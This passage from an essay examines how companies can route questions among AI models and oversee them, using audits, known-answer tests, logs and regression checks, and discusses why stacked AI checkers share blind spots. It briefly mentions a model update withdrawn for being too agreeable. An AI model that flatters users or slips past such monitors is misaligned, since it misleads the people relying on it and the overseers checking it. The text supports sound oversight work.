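OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* says that on Plus and Pro, even typing "think harder" no longer changes the reasoning level, although as of October ChatGPT could still switch automatically for safety. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* adds that older models may still route requests for safety or personal finance features. On the Business plan, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*, automatic reasoning can use up a customer's reasoning allowance even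 while Instant is selected. Usage limits still trigger switches too. OpenAI states that subscribers to the $200 Pro plan move automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking when they use up their weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance.

Without a router, the user has to do the coordinating. An employee who doesn't know about the amendment has little reason to press "Think" before asking about the cleaners. The Decoder points out that the button gives Luna more time but does not call a stronger model, so pressing it may not be enough.

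A case like this can show that a kind of failure happens in a real product, and the release notes date each change reliably. But we can't tell from it why usage changed, because OpenAI introduced new models, a router and a new menu at the same time, published no comparison group, and did not disclose how the router worked. The claim about lost users comes from one unnamed source and includes no figure. The withdrawal also doesn't show that the router chose badly, since a router could escalate exactly the right questions and still lose people who dislike waiting.

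### Must the layer be as capable as its modules?

It may seem that a weak coordinator can't manage strong modules. The argument has three premises:

- To assign a task well, the layer must know which module is likely to succeed.
- To know that, it must be able to judge the modules' answers.
- Judging an answer takes at least as much skill as producing it.

If all three are true, the layer must be at least as capable as its best module.

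The premise about assignment is true, but the layer needs only approximate knowledge of the modules' success rates. When the penalty for an error is 100, module B is a better choice than module A if B's success rate is above 79%. The layer's estimate of 85% could therefore be almost six points too high, and B would still be the right choice.

A coordinating layer can use a track record to route questions without being able to judge the answers itself. A hospital receptionist can send a patient with chest pain to a cardiologist without being able to diagnose the heart. Similarly, a simple table can send contract questions to the contract-law model because the lawyer graded 300 of its answers. ARIA, the method for timing advice described earlier, also works from past results and does not judge whether the executor's work is right. Expertise is still necessary, but it comes from whoever graded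 the results and can far exceed the layer's own.

The premise that checking an answer takes as much skill as producing it fails for formal proofs, which are far easier to check than to find, but it largely holds for a claim that no document adds an exit fee.

The conclusion is also unclear when the modules are specialists. If module B is better at general questions and the contract-law model is better at contracts, a layer at least as capable as both would need to match each in its own field. It could then do all the work itself, and the company would need the other modules only to save money or limit permissions.

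The argument is stronger for an orchestrator than for a router, because an orchestrator writes the assignments and has to understand the task well enough to divide it. In the earlier example, GPT-5 described a novel as a film, so the worker received a misleading assignment, and even a more capable worker might have failed.

Another argument for a simple coordinating layer is that it is easier to verify, which is the idea behind the Simplex architecture. Engineers can fully check a program that holds every outgoing letter, but not a large language model, so a more capable coordinator may make the system harder to trust.

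However, neither a track record nor a simple switch is designed to detect a new kind of error. Suppose module A starts to confuse two cleaning firms with similar names and quotes the wrong firm's contract. Its past pass rate is still high, and the program that holds letters never checks replies to employees. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too agreeable, and later published an account of what the company had missed.

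A more capable layer might notice the wrong firm's name, but only if it reads the files, and it may share the module's blind spots, as AI judges often do. Simple monitors can sometimes detect unexpected errors too, without identifying the cause, as long as the error changes something they count. In June 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to its model o4-mini less than a week after release. The update was meant to improve the length of responses, but automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags.

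The counter-reply therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the original argument. Someone or something in the system must be able to recognise an error that nobody expected, but the lawyer can do this instead of the layer by reading a sample of answers.

### Who checks the checker?

If the layer checks module A, something has to check the layer, and something else has to check that. Adding more checkers of the same kind soon stops helping. Suppose each checker misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, two checkers together miss 4% and three miss 0.8%. But if half of each checker's misses are errors that every checker misses, perhaps because they all read the same incomplete file, two checkers miss 11.1% and three miss 10.1%. Adding more checkers can't bring the rate below 10%.

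In practice, a company can stop the regress with evidence that doesn't come from another model reading the same material, such as the cleaners' final bill or what the lawyer finds in the archive. It can also make each level of checking much smaller than the one below. If the lawyer grades 10 answers a day and a second lawyer regrades one of them, the second level adds little work but can show whether the first lawyer's grades are reliable.

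**Random audits.** The lawyer should grade a random sample of the answers the layer accepted, because reviewing only escalated cases can't uncover the errors it let through. Suppose the layer escalates 50 of the day's 1,000 requests and the lawyer audits 10 of the other 950. After 20 working days without an error, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of accepted answers are wrong, which could still mean up to 14 a day. Random audits are also poor at finding rare errors. If one answer in 1,000 contains a disastrous mistake, 200 audits have only an 18% chance of including one, so the lawyer should also review every answer that could lead to ending a contract.

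The log should record which module answered, its version and settings, which files it opened, and the estimates the layer used to choose it. These records help trace a wrong answer to the module or the layer. Software should write them, because a module's output may misidentify the active model.

**Known-answer tasks.** The company can submit questions whose answers it knows, including the one about the cleaners, through the same window that employees use. Suppose the system normally gets 90% of such questions right, and the company sends it 50 a day with an alarm set to sound at 10 or more failures. The alarm will sound on about 2.5% of days when nothing has changed. If the true success rate drops to 80%, it will sound on about 56% of days. To locate the fault, an engineer can give the failed questions directly to the module that should have received them. If that module answers correctly,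 the fault is probably in the layer. The company should replace some of the questions regularly so that developers don't tune the system to a fixed set.

**Retesting after changes.** When a supplier updates module A, the company can run the old and new versions on the same 300 graded questions. Suppose the old version alone is right on 15 questions and the new version alone is right on 5. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least this uneven only about 4% of the time, so the update has probably made A worse, even though its overall score fell by only 3.3 percentage points.

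The company can't retest after a change it doesn't know about, and the supplier may not know either. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI deliberately reduced two of the thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT and lowered a third, "Extended", by mistake. It restored that setting on February 4. For 25 days, the model's name and the setting's label stayed the same while the model spent less time on each answer. Daily known-answer tasks might detect such a change. The company can also give every pass rate an expiry date, so that the layer stops relying on old results even if no supplier announces an update.
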